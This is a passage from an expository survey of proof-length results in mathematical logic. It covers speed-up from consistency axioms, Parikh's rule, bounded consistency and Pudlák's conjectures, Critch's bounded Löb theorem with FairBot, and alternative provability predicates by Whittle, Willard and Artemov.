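The theorem guarantees only that some proofs become shorter, and the examples in its proof are artificial. An agent that already believes C learns nothing about ψ from "C or ψ". The sentence k has content of its own, but only about the proofs of a sentence built from k.

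Pudlák gives simpler examples, using fast-growing functions f that T can prove are defined for every input. Under mild conditions, any proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, whereas T + Con(T) can prove it in about as many symbols as n has digits. This speed-up is smaller than Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's, which exceeds every computable function, but Pudlák's sentences are explicit. However, they are about T's own proofs, so an agent working on prime numbers or maps might never need them.

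Much less is known about ordinary mathematics. Pudlák wrote in 1998 that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak proof systems. He called it a distant goal to show that a theorem whose known proofs are all long, such as the four-colour theorem, has no short proof in a reasonable theory. Without such a lower bound, we can't show that Con(T) greatly shortens the proof of a theorem like this, even if someone finds a short proof that uses Con(T).

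The axiom might still be useful in practice, despite the lack of examples. Pudlák supposes that someone has proved that standard set theory has no feasible proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. A proof from set theory plus its consistency statement might still be short. Pudlák finds this disturbing, because even a very difficult lower bound on proof length would not explain why mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture.

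### Shorter proofs of the same theorems

An agent can also shorten proofs without gaining any new theorems about sets. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends standard set theory (ZF, which in Pudlák's version includes the axiom of choice) by adding classes, which may be too large to be sets. Every sentence about sets that GB proves is already a theorem of ZF, but some of the ZF proofs are much longer. Let 2_n be a tower of n twos, so that 2_3 is 2^(2^2), or 16. Pudlák proved that GB has a proof of Con_ZF(2_n) whose size is polynomial in n, while any ZF proof needs at least a fixed power of 2_n symbols.

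This speed-up has a computable bound, as does the speed-up from any extension that adds no theorems in the original language. Given n, a program can list all the proofs in GB of at most n symbols that end in sentences about sets, then search for a proof of each sentence in ZF. Every search ends because ZF proves all these sentences, and the length of the longest proof found is a bound. For T + Con(T), the corresponding search may never end, because some sentences on the list may not be theorems of T.

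### From "p is provable" to p

Parikh (1972), in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*, found that proofs of p can be much longer than proofs of □p. *Provable Fixed Points in IΔ0 + Ω1* (Carbone, 1991) states Parikh's result for PA as the claim that, for every primitive recursive function g, some theorem s has no proof with a code of g(z) or less, where z is the smallest code of a proof of □s. Primitive recursive functions can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance, and they include exponentials and towers of exponentials. A proof's code number is at most roughly exponential in its size, so the difference in the number of symbols is also enormous.

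We can prove this for any consistent T using Löb's theorem. Assume that g is increasing and that T proves that it is. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence s that is equivalent in T to "some number z codes a proof of □s, and no number up to g(z) codes a proof of s".

1. Reason in T, and suppose that □s has a proof with code z. Either s has a proof with code at most g(z), in which case □s holds, or it has no such proof, in which case s holds.
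2. Since s states that a search succeeds, T proves s → □s. With step 1, this gives □□s → □s.
3. By Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence □s, T proves □s.
4. Let z now be the smallest code of an actual proof of □s. If s has a proof with code at most g(z), T proves s. If it has no such proof, s is true, and T can prove it by calculation. T therefore proves s in either case.
5. Suppose the smallest code of a proof of s were at most g(z). T could confirm that no number below z codes a proof of □s. For z and every larger number y, g(y) would be at least g(z), so s would have a proof with code at most g(y). T would then refute s, although it also proves s. A consistent T cannot do this, so the smallest code of a proof of s is greater than g(z).

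Buss notes that Parikh also extended the result to repeated uses of □. An agent can use these short proofs by adopting a rule that lets it infer p from □p. If T is Σ1-sound, this rule adds no theorems, because whenever T proves □p, □p is true, so T also proves p. Henk (2016), in *Nonstandard Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, studies provability with this rule under the name "Parikh provability".

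Unlike the reflection schema, which would let the agent assume □p → p for any p, the rule applies only after the agent has proved □p. It therefore does not lead to the contradiction in Löb's theorem or give the agent a proof of Con(T).

For the sentences Con_T(f(n)), the rule shortens proofs about as much as the axiom Con(T) does. T has a short proof that each of these sentences is provable in T. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if T is consistent, it can prove the sentence by checking all proofs up to length f(n). Pudlák shows that this argument needs about as many symbols as n has digits. The rule then lets the agent assert Con_T(f(n)) without making the check.

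Petr Hájek, Franco Montagna and Pudlák (1993) give a more natural example, using a weak fragment of arithmetic that cannot prove that 2^x exists for every x. The fragment can prove that any particular tower of twos exists, but its proof for a tower of 2^n twos needs at least some constant multiple of 2^n symbols. A proof of size polynomial in n is enough for the fragment to show that this existence claim is provable. The claim is about an ordinary number and does not mention proofs or consistency.

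The agent cannot prove in general that the rule adds no theorems. To do so, it would have to prove □□p → □p for every p, and by Löb's theorem it can prove that for a given p only if it already proves □p. Even if T is consistent, adding the rule can make it inconsistent. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own □⊥, and the rule then gives ⊥.

In general, the agent can use the rule to prove p exactly when T proves p preceded by some number of boxes, possibly none. The rule therefore makes a consistent T inconsistent exactly when T proves one of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. Exactly the same theories become inconsistent after finitely many additions of predecessor axioms. For example, PA + □□□⊥ proves ⊥ preceded by three of its own boxes, and applying the rule three times removes them.

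### Comparing proofs in modal logic

GL cannot express Parikh's result because its formulas do not compare proofs. In 1979, David Guaspari and Robert Solovay extended GL with formulas such as □A ≺ □B, which means that some proof of A has a smaller code than every proof of B. When g(z) = z, Parikh's sentence is a solution of p ↔ (□□p ≺ □p). The proof above shows that every solution is a theorem.

In 1988 Dick de Jongh and Montagna determined which comparisons of the form □B(p) ≺ □C(p) have only provable solutions in PA. Here B and C are formulas of GL. If p is their only letter, the criterion, which Carbone restates, amounts to two conditions:

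- GL proves B(⊤).
- □B(⊥) → □C(⊥) is false at some rank.

The first condition is necessary because, once p is provable, B(p) is equivalent to B(⊤). If B(⊤) were not provable, the proof of B(p) that p asserts could not exist. We can check the second condition rank by rank, as with the earlier self-referential sentences:

| What p asserts | Does GL prove B(⊤)? | Is the conditional false at some rank? | Are all solutions provable? |
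|---|---|---|---|
| □p has a proof before p | yes | yes, at rank 1 | yes |
| □□p has a proof before □p | yes | yes, at rank 2 | yes |
| p has a proof before □p | yes | no | no |
| ¬p has a proof before p | no | yes, at rank 1 | no |

The last row is Rosser's sentence. The first two rows show that Parikh's original result and a repeated version follow from the same criterion.

These comparisons show only that one proof comes before another. De Jongh and Montagna's second paper, *Much Shorter Proofs* (1989), extended the analysis to large gaps. According to Carbone, the gap can be any computable function that PA can prove has a value for every input, including some that grow faster than every primitive recursive function. Carbone and Montagna's *Much shorter proofs* (1990) continued this work in a bimodal logic, which has two modal operators.

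Carbone later showed that the two conditions also guarantee provable solutions in IΔ0 + Ω1, a theory much weaker than PA that allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. The argument above relied on the principle that s → □s for every halting claim s, which this theory probably does not prove in full. Carbone replaced it with a weaker principle discovered by Albert Visser, so Parikh's shortening of proofs also occurs in this theory.

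## Consistency up to a given proof length

An agent that will only ever write short proofs needs only Con_T(n), the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer", for a large enough n, rather than Con(T). If T is consistent, it proves Con_T(n) for each particular n, since a proof can list every string of up to n symbols and check that none proves a contradiction. But T does not prove that Con_T(n) holds for every n, because that claim is equivalent to Con(T).

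### The length of the proofs

Checking every string is impractical, because the number of strings grows exponentially with n. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) of polynomial length, meaning that a fixed power of n bounds their length. He also proved that they need at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that the proof adapts Gödel's argument to short proofs:

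1. Let δ be a sentence equivalent in T to "T has no proof of δ with n symbols or fewer".
2. If T had such a proof, a calculation in T would verify it and so refute δ. This would give a proof of a contradiction with at most q(n) symbols, for some polynomial q.
3. So if T is consistent, every proof of δ has more than n symbols.
4. T has a short proof of step 2, and therefore of Con_T(q(n)) → δ.
5. A proof of Con_T(q(n)) thus cannot be much shorter than n, since it would give a proof of δ that is too short.

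If q(n) grows like n^d, a proof of Con_T(m) needs roughly m^(1/d) symbols. The bound applies to every consistent theory that contains a certain weak arithmetic and has axioms that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

Pudlák answered Friedman's question in 1986 by constructing proofs of polynomial length. T cannot define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, so it cannot carry out the usual consistency proof, which shows that every theorem is true. But T can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, and a proof with n symbols contains no formula longer than n. So for each n, a proof in T can use a truth definition that covers only formulas of up to n symbols. This definition gets longer as n increases, but the length of the whole proof is still polynomial in n.

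This upper bound holds for theories that have finitely many axioms and are *sequential*, which roughly means that they can code finite sequences of their own objects. It also holds for some theories with axiom schemas, including PA and standard set theory. In 1987 Pudlák obtained tighter bounds for proof systems with a naming rule, which lets a proof name an object it has shown to exist. There the shortest proof has at least a constant multiple of n/(log n)² symbols, and for finitely axiomatised sequential theories a constant multiple of n is enough.

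T + Con(T) can prove that T is consistent up to proof length n just by substituting n into its new axiom. This takes about as many symbols as n has digits, which is about log₂ n in binary.

The bounds for n = 1,000,000 are as follows, where A, B, c, d, e, k and ε are unknown positive constants that depend on the theory and the proof system.

| Proof of Con_T(n) | Number of symbols | For n = 1,000,000 |
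|---|---|---|
| In T, by checking every string | at least 2^n | about 10^301,030 |
| In T, by truth definitions | at most A·n^k | A·10^(6k) |
| In T, by truth definitions, with finitely many axioms and the naming rule | at most B·n | 1,000,000·B |
| Any proof in T, with the naming rule | at least c·n/(log n)² | about 2,500·c |
| Any proof in T | at least d·n^ε | d·10^(6ε) |
| In T + Con(T) | about e·log n | about 20·e |

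Because the constants are unknown, the table shows only growth rates. Doubling n squares the number of strings to check and doubles the linear bound, but adds only one binary digit to the proof in T + Con(T).

### The bounded consistency of T + Con(T)

Before adopting Con(T), an agent might want to check that T1 = T + Con(T) has no short proof of a contradiction. Let Con_T1(n) be the statement that T1 has no proof of a contradiction of length at most n. If T1 is consistent, T proves Con_T1(n) for every n by checking all strings up to that length. The truth-definition method is less useful here because it assumes that all the axioms of T1 are true, including Con(T). It therefore yields a polynomial-length proof in T of Con(T) → Con_T1(n), but not of Con_T1(n) itself.

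In 1986 Pudlák asked whether T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T1(n). He conjectures that it does not, and more generally that T has no such proofs of Con_V(n) for any theory V that proves Con(T). A weaker conjecture is that for every T there is some consistent V such that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_V(n).

Pudlák gives a reason to expect the difficulty to begin at T1. Suppose every theory had polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of the theory one step above it. Then T would have such proofs for T1, and T1 would have them for T2 = T1 + Con(T1). Combining these would give polynomial-length proofs in T of the bounded consistency of T2, and the same argument works for every later finite stage.

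The weaker conjecture also implies that Pudlák's polynomial upper bound fails for some theories with infinitely many axioms. If T and V are as in the conjecture, then adding to T every true sentence of the form "N does not code a proof of a contradiction in V" gives a theory that has no polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency.

*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) shows that, however long the proofs are, T1 cannot prove that a given program outputs a proof of Con_T1(n) in T for every n. Suppose it could. Each Con_T1(n) is the claim that a certain search never succeeds, and T1 proves □p → p for every sentence p of this kind, where □ is provability in T. T1 would then prove that Con_T1(n) holds for every n, and so prove its own consistency. By contrast, T does prove that, for every n, it can prove Con_T(n).

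### Slow consistency

A theory T can have short proofs of the bounded consistency statements for T+φ even when φ is a true sentence that T does not prove. For any finitely axiomatised sequential T, Pavel Hrubeš used a variant of Rosser's sentence to construct such a φ, for which T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_(T+φ)(n). *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a less artificial example, the slow consistency statement for PA.

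The fast-growing function F in this statement belongs to a hierarchy that starts with F_0(n) = n + 1. Each later function applies the previous one n + 1 times, starting from n, so F_1(n) = 2n + 1 and F_2 grows exponentially. The hierarchy continues through the infinite ordinals, and at a limit ordinal the value at n comes from an earlier function chosen according to n. F is the function at stage ε0, the first in the hierarchy that PA cannot prove is defined for every n.

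Slow consistency is the statement that, for every n, if F(n) has a value, then IΣn is consistent. It is equivalent to the ordinary consistency statement for PA if we list PA's axioms so slowly that induction for formulas of complexity n appears only at step F(n). Repeating slow consistency ε0 times gives a statement equivalent to Con(PA).

Freund and Pakhomov showed that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of PA plus slow consistency. The argument has two parts:

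1. The weak theory IΣ1 proves that, for every n, if F(n) has a value, then PA plus slow consistency has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer.
2. For each particular n, PA has a polynomial-length proof that F(n) has a value. Writing out the calculation would take far too long, so the proof uses Gentzen's method for induction along ordinals.

The same approach cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture. Suppose PA proved the first part with Con(PA) in place of slow consistency. PA proves that, for every n, PA proves that F(n) has a value. PA would therefore prove that it proves every bounded consistency statement for PA + Con(PA). As with the program above, PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency.

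### What a proof or refutation would imply

Pudlák's conjectures are closely related to a question about propositional logic. A *tautology* is a propositional formula that is true under every assignment of truth values to its letters. A *propositional proof system* is an efficient method of checking proofs in which every tautology, and no other formula, has a proof. The system is *optimal* if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system.

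Every sound theory T gives such a system, in which a proof of the formula t is a proof in T of the sentence "t is a tautology". Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1989 that the weaker conjecture is true exactly when no optimal proof system exists. Stronger theories seem to have shorter proofs of some tautologies, and since theories can always be made stronger, Pudlák expects that no system is optimal. He acknowledges that there is no formal evidence for these conjectures.

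A proof of the weaker conjecture would imply that NP and coNP are different. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check efficiently, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. If the two classes were the same, every true sentence Con_V(n) would have a certificate of length polynomial in n. We could then build a theory whose axioms are these sentences padded with their certificates, and it would prove Con_V(n) in polynomial length for every consistent V. Since NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, a proof of the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so one is unlikely soon.

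A refutation would have less dramatic consequences. If T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T1(n), only the stronger conjecture would be refuted, since T might still lack such proofs for some other theory. Refuting the weaker conjecture would show that an optimal proof system exists. This would imply that among pairs of NP problems with no "yes" instance in common, there is one pair to which all the others reduce. It would not prove that NP = coNP, because even an optimal system might need very long proofs for some tautologies.

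### Cryptography based on missing short proofs

In *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025), Rahul Ilango used a closely related assumption to construct a new kind of zero-knowledge proof. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual guarantee is that a program called a simulator could produce indistinguishable proofs without knowing the prover's secret. Ilango's version weakens this guarantee. *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs* (Krajíček, 2026) restates the weaker guarantee in terms of a theory T. The simulator need not exist, as long as T has no polynomial-length proof that it doesn't.

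Suppose the prover knows truth values that make a formula φ true. The prover shows that either φ can be true or another formula ψ can be false, using a method that hides which alternative it relied on. Since ψ is a tautology, the verifier can correctly conclude that φ can be true. Anyone with truth values that make ψ false could produce the same kind of proof without knowing anything about φ, and would therefore have a simulator. No such values exist, but Ilango assumes that for every proof system there are tautologies ψ, one for each size, without polynomial-length proofs. Krajíček chooses tautologies that are hard to prove in a theory slightly stronger than T, and shows that T then has no polynomial-length proof that no small simulator exists.

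This weaker guarantee is still enough to show that some statements are true. If T has polynomial-length proofs that the simulator's existence implies a statement of a certain simple form, the statement is true for all large enough sizes, even if there is no simulator. If it were false at such a size, T would have a short proof of its negation, and therefore a short proof that the simulator does not exist, which the guarantee rules out.

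Krajíček points out that a verifier who knows how the prover generates the formulas ψ could add the axiom that they are all tautologies. The proofs would then no longer be zero-knowledge relative to the enlarged theory. Also, no one has proved that any construction of ψ works, even assuming that suitable tautologies exist.

### Trusting proofs up to a fixed length

The agent can also prove that its short proofs are reliable, not just that they avoid contradiction. For any sentence p and any number x, T proves:

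If some number up to x codes a proof of p, then p.

As in Łełyk and Nicolai's argument, T either proves p or proves that none of these numbers codes a proof of p. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because T proves the conditional separately for each x. A single proof covering every x would give □p → p, which T proves only if it proves p.

T can also prove that it proves the conditional for every x. This is harder to show for IΔ0 + Ω1, the weak theory from Carbone's work, because it cannot prove that 2^x always exists, and so cannot show that there is always a proof long enough to record all x checks. Verbrugge and Visser (1994), in *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic*, nevertheless proved the result for this theory, using partial truth definitions similar to Pudlák's, and called it the small reflection principle. They also showed that, if NP ≠ coNP, IΔ0 + Ω1 does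 not in general prove s → □s when s is a claim that one proof comes before another. The small reflection principle can sometimes be used instead.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Now suppose that the limit on proof length increases with a number k, and that one proof in T covers every k. Let □_m p mean "T has a proof of p with at most m symbols". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that a version of Löb's theorem then applies:

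If T proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) holds for every k, then there is a number K such that T proves p(k) for every k > K.

The theorem assumes that T can write the number k with about log k symbols and can use abbreviations in its proofs. The function f must be computable, and f(k) must grow faster than E(a·log k) for every constant a, where E(m) is a bound on the number of symbols T needs to verify a proof of m symbols. Critch expects E to be roughly linear for practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because if f(k) were less than the number of symbols in k, no proof within the limit could contain p(k), and the assumption would hold trivially for false sentences too.

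The proof follows that of Löb's theorem while keeping track of length:

1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula S(k) that is equivalent in T to □_g(k) S(k) → p(k).
2. Reason in T, and suppose that S(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols. Verifying this proof takes at most E(g(k)) symbols. Together, the proof and its verification give a proof of p(k). For large k, this has fewer than f(k) symbols, so p(k) holds by assumption.
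3. Step 2 proves S(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the result has fewer than g(k) symbols.
4. S(k) therefore has a proof within the limit in step 2, and p(k) follows.

If p(k) is a contradiction for every k and f has no upper limit, the assumption is equivalent to Con(T), and the theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

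Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. His program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, with at most k symbols, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is large, although it might seem that each would wait for the other and then defect. To see why, let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k". By the design of the program, T proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for every k, so by the theorem p(k) holds for all large k. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all failed to find this answer or gave an invalid argument for it.

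FairBot benefits from Löb's theorem because its design makes the conditional true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) contrasts this with its own approach, which gives agents a logic that avoids the Löbian obstacle. But FairBot's success does not give an agent a way to prove its own consistency.

### An agent with a finite lifetime

Suppose an agent will write at most N symbols of proof during its lifetime. If its theorems ever contradicted each other, its proofs could be combined into a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than N symbols. So, apart from this small difference, Con_T(N) guarantees that the agent will never contradict itself. If T is consistent, Con_T(N) is a theorem, so the agent doesn't need to bet on it.

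The proof must also fit into the agent's lifetime of N symbols. If proving Con_T(n) takes B·n symbols with B greater than 1, the agent can only prove its consistency up to length N/B. If it takes n² symbols, an agent with a lifetime of a million symbols can only prove its consistency up to length one thousand. The known lower bounds do not rule out a proof of Con_T(N) shorter than N, so some agents might be able to prove their consistency for their whole lifetime.

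Alternatively, the agent could adopt Con_T(N) as an axiom. Unlike Con(T), this axiom never causes a new contradiction. If T is consistent, T already proves the axiom, and if T is inconsistent, T already proves everything. The axiom is therefore safe even for T = PA + ¬Con(PA), which becomes inconsistent when the agent adds Con(T). But a short proof that uses the new axiom may correspond to a proof in T with more than N symbols, and Con_T(N) does not rule out a contradiction of that length.

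None of this would reassure someone who doubts that T is consistent. An inconsistent T also proves Con_T(N), and the short proofs by truth definitions rely on the axioms in doubt. Checking every string would give independent evidence but is not feasible. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic who finds the general statement Con(PA) meaningless but understands Con_PA(n) when n is small enough to be practical. She might accept a proof in a system weaker than PA. Pudlák and others conjecture that such proofs cannot have polynomial length. If they are right, any proof she accepts will only rule out contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she may still think it worth searching for a longer contradiction.

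## Asserting consistency by changing what counts as proof or consistency

An agent can also keep its axioms and change what it means by "provable" or "consistent". Gödel's second theorem applies when a theory has a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, a provability predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, and a single sentence that expresses the theory's consistency. If any of these is missing, the agent may be able to prove something that at least resembles its own consistency.

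### Provable and consistent, provable and true

Marchal's modified notion of provability, ■p, is defined as □p ∧ ◇p, "p is provable and consistent". If T is consistent, ■ holds of exactly the theorems of T, because a consistent theory that proves p does not refute p. T easily proves ¬■⊥, the consistency statement for ■, because ■⊥ implies that T does not refute ⊥, and T can prove that it does.

However, a consistent T cannot prove ■p for any p, not even for ⊤. If T proves p, then p is consistent with T exactly when T is consistent, so ■p is equivalent to □p ∧ Con(T), and ■⊤ is equivalent to Con(T). To prove any ■p, T would therefore have to prove Con(T), which it cannot do if it is consistent.

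So ■ violates the first derivability condition, which would let the agent infer ■p from p. It satisfies the second condition but not the third. In fact, GL proves ¬■■p for every p, because ■■p implies both Con(T) and □Con(T), which are incompatible by the formalised second incompleteness theorem. The agent learns nothing about T from ¬■⊥. To conclude that T is consistent, it would also need to know that ■ applies to the theorems of T, which already requires Con(T).

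The combination □p ∧ p, "p is provable and true", satisfies all three derivability conditions, and T also proves (□p ∧ p) → p for every p. If a formula N(x) expressed this combination for every sentence with code x, Löb's theorem would make T inconsistent. No such formula exists, because "the sentence with code x is provable and true" needs a truth predicate, which T cannot define. The agent can write □p ∧ p for each particular p by writing out p itself, but the diagonal lemma applies only to formulas with a variable, so it does not apply to these separate sentences.

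This is why Marchal holds that a consistent machine can assert its own consistency but cannot even define its own soundness. The agent also gains no new information from □p ∧ p, since it must prove p before it can assert the conjunction.

### Proofs with a built-in check for contradictions

Another approach is to disqualify some proofs. Whittle's *Proving Unprovability* (2017) describes two ways to do this, which correspond to ideas of Rosser and Feferman.

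In Rosser's version, a proof of p counts only if no proof of ¬p is as short or shorter. A consistent T can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 counts. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, so no proof of 0 = 1 that is as long or longer counts, and T can prove that no shorter string is a proof of 0 = 1. T also proves that p and ¬p never both have proofs that count, because each proof would have to be shorter than the other.

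If T is consistent, this rule disqualifies no proofs, so the theorems are the same as before. The first derivability condition still holds, because T can prove that a given proof has no shorter rival. By Löb's theorem, at least one of the other two conditions must fail. Which one fails depends on how the proofs are ordered.

Feferman's 1960 version restricts the axioms instead. A proof counts only if the axioms of T, up to and including the longest one used in the proof, are consistent. A proof of 0 = 1 that counted would derive a contradiction from consistent axioms, so T can prove that no such proof exists.

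When T is PA, this version satisfies the first two derivability conditions but not the third. The first holds because PA proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, so for any actual proof, PA can prove that the proof counts. The second holds because PA can combine a proof of p with a proof of p → q, since one of the two initial lists of axioms contains the other. The third fails because PA can verify an ordinary proof by calculation, but to verify that the proof counts, it must also show that a search for a contradiction never succeeds, and it has no general way to do this.

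With ordinary provability, a consistent agent cannot prove of any sentence that it will never prove it. With Feferman's version, PA can prove this even of Con(PA), by an argument that Whittle credits to a referee:

1. Suppose Con(PA) has a proof that counts. This is also an ordinary proof, so by the formalised second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.
2. The inconsistency of PA is a halting claim. If it is true, it has a proof that counts.
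3. Con(PA) and its negation then both have proofs that count, and together these give a proof of 0 = 1 that counts. This is impossible.

Whittle objects that building in consistency makes the question of whether a system is consistent trivial. The system for arithmetic in Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze* turned out to be inconsistent, and either of the two rules would make it consistent, though clearly not adequate. With such a rule in place, the useful question is whether the system would be consistent without it, and PA cannot answer this about itself.

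The agent could instead keep its ordinary proofs and use one of the new predicates only to describe them. Whittle thinks this changes the subject. The agent then proves that 0 = 1 lacks a property that applies to the same sentences as provability only if T is consistent.

According to Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, the logician Georg Kreisel came to hold that a formula expresses provability only if the theory proves simple facts about it, such as the derivability conditions. This requirement would rule out both Rosser's predicate and Feferman's. Visser rejects it because he sees no reason why a formula's meaning should vary with the theory that uses it. Whittle's objection relies only on the fact that the new predicates, by definition, describe something other than the existence of a proof in T, so it does not depend on Kreisel's view.

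### A new predicate for provability

Whittle's own proposal adds a new predicate to the language. It follows Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, on which we can largely learn the word "true" from the rule that we may call a sentence true exactly when we may assert it. Starting from T, Whittle constructs a larger theory, here called T⁺, with a predicate Pr that means "provable in T⁺". Two rules govern it:

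- From p, infer Pr(p).
- From ¬p, infer ¬Pr(p).

An extra axiom states that if every sentence in a finite set is provable, so is every logical consequence of the set. With this axiom, T⁺ can prove its own consistency. It refutes ⊥, so by the second rule it proves ¬Pr(⊥). Since ⊥ follows from p and ¬p together, the axiom implies that ⊥ would be provable if both of them were, so at least one of them is unprovable.

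Whittle shows that if T is sound, every theorem of T⁺ is true when Pr means provability in T⁺. The proof is by induction on the number of times a derivation uses the two rules. A sentence derived with n uses is true under any interpretation of Pr that is consistent, closed under logic and includes everything derivable with fewer than n uses. The set of all theorems of T⁺ is one such interpretation.

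T⁺ satisfies the first two derivability conditions for Pr, so it must violate the third. It does not prove every instance of Pr(p) → Pr(Pr(p)), although all of them are true. If a sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability in T⁺, then T⁺ neither proves nor refutes it, and does not settle whether it is provable. Whittle agrees that the third condition is desirable, but says that the reflection schema is too, and that no theory can have every property we would like. He compares this with truth. Kripke's languages contain their own truth predicates, though Tarski's theorem might seem to rule this out for any reasonable language, but they give up some principles about truth.

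Whittle also considers giving up other assumptions. One of his theories satisfies all three conditions and proves its own consistency, but the diagonal lemma fails because the theory's language can express so little about its own sentences. Another can prove that sentences asserting their own unprovability are unprovable, but it gives up part of classical logic. For example, if b and c both name the sentence ¬Pr(c), the theory proves b = c and ¬Pr(b), but not ¬Pr(c).

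T⁺ avoids the objection about Frege, because if T is inconsistent, so is T⁺. But if T⁺ is consistent, it still can't prove the arithmetic sentence that states its consistency. A program can list the theorems of T⁺, so arithmetic has a standard formula for provability in T⁺, and Gödel's theorem applies to that formula. T⁺ therefore cannot prove that this formula and Pr agree. The agent can assert "I am consistent" using the new predicate, but it cannot conclude that a search through its own theorems will never find a contradiction. An agent that adopts the rule leading from ¬p to ¬Pr(p) is also already assuming that it is consistent.

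### Arithmetic without unlimited growth

Willard keeps a standard notion of proof and weakens the arithmetic. His theories contain the self-including axiom, which makes stronger theories inconsistent. They replace addition and multiplication with operations whose results never exceed their largest input, including subtraction, division, logarithms and roots. The theories can express "z is the sum of x and y" using subtraction, but some of them cannot prove that addition is *total*, meaning that every two numbers have a sum.

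The proof of Gödel's theorem constructs new proofs from old ones. For example, the third derivability condition requires that, for any given proof, there is a second proof that the first is correct, and the second has a larger code. If a theory cannot prove that large enough numbers exist, it may be unable to prove that the second proof exists.

These theories can be strong in other respects. For any consistent extension A of PA, Willard constructs a theory that includes all of A's theorems of the form "this search never succeeds", translated into the new vocabulary. If A is PA + Con(PA), Willard's theory includes a translation of Con(PA).

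How much arithmetic such a theory can keep depends on the kind of proof its consistency axiom covers. Hilbert-style proofs use modus ponens, so they can prove a lemma and then apply it. Semantic tableaux and other cut-free proofs cannot, and are sometimes vastly longer as a result. Strong theories can prove that any Hilbert-style proof of a contradiction would yield a cut-free one. Willard's theories cannot prove this, so they can rule out cut-free proofs of a contradiction without ruling out Hilbert-style ones.

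| What the theory proves total | Kind of proof | Can it prove its own consistency without being inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | Hilbert-style | No (Pudlák) |
| Successor, the step from x to x + 1 | Hilbert-style | No, if it also proves PA's universal theorems about subtraction and division (Solovay) |
| Neither addition, multiplication nor successor | Hilbert-style | Yes, in one of Willard's systems |
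| Addition but not multiplication | Cut-free | Yes, in another of Willard's systems |

Pudlák's result covers every extension of Robinson's arithmetic (Q), which has addition and multiplication but no induction. In Visser's more general modern version, a computably listed theory is inconsistent if it can interpret Q together with the theory's own consistency statement. A theory interprets a set of axioms by translating them into its own theorems, so the result also applies to set theory. Solovay extended Pudlák's result and communicated the extension privately to Willard.

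Löb's theorem also has a counterpart for these weak theories. Willard shows that even without a total successor operation, they cannot prove the reflection schema for all sentences of the form "this search never succeeds". They can prove a restricted version, which he calls the *tangibility reflection principle*: if p has a proof and x is "tangible", then p holds when its universal quantifiers range only over numbers up to x. In the system for Hilbert-style proofs, x is tangible if some number is greater than x + 1. The sentence 0 = 1 has no quantifiers to restrict, so applying the principle to it gives ordinary consistency.

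Willard offers this as a partial explanation of how people can trust their own reasoning despite Gödel's theorem. A thinker may assume that whatever he proves holds for all numbers of reasonable size. This has a serious drawback, since an agent using the system for Hilbert-style proofs cannot prove that every number has a successor.

One might doubt whether a formula can express consistency at all in such a weak theory. In 1976, Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson studied PA⁻, which has the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order but no induction. They showed that, with a certain coding of proofs, PA⁻ cannot prove the consistency of a toy theory whose only sentences are ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥ and whose only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥. Some structures that satisfy PA⁻ contain an infinite "proof" in this toy theory. It begins with endless copies of the axiom and ends with endless copies of ⊥, with no first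 ⊥, so each ⊥ follows from an earlier one.

Kreisel thought results like this had no philosophical interest, because the formula does not express consistency in a theory that cannot prove basic facts about proofs. Visser thinks the formula can keep the meaning it has in a stronger theory. If he is right, an agent using one of Willard's theories does assert its own consistency. But it does so by adopting an axiom, and showing that the axiom is safe requires Willard's proof, which comes from outside the theory.

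### Artemov's consistency schema

Sergei Artemov keeps both PA and its usual notion of proof but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he argues that for Hilbert, consistency was an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation. The series can be written as

"n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

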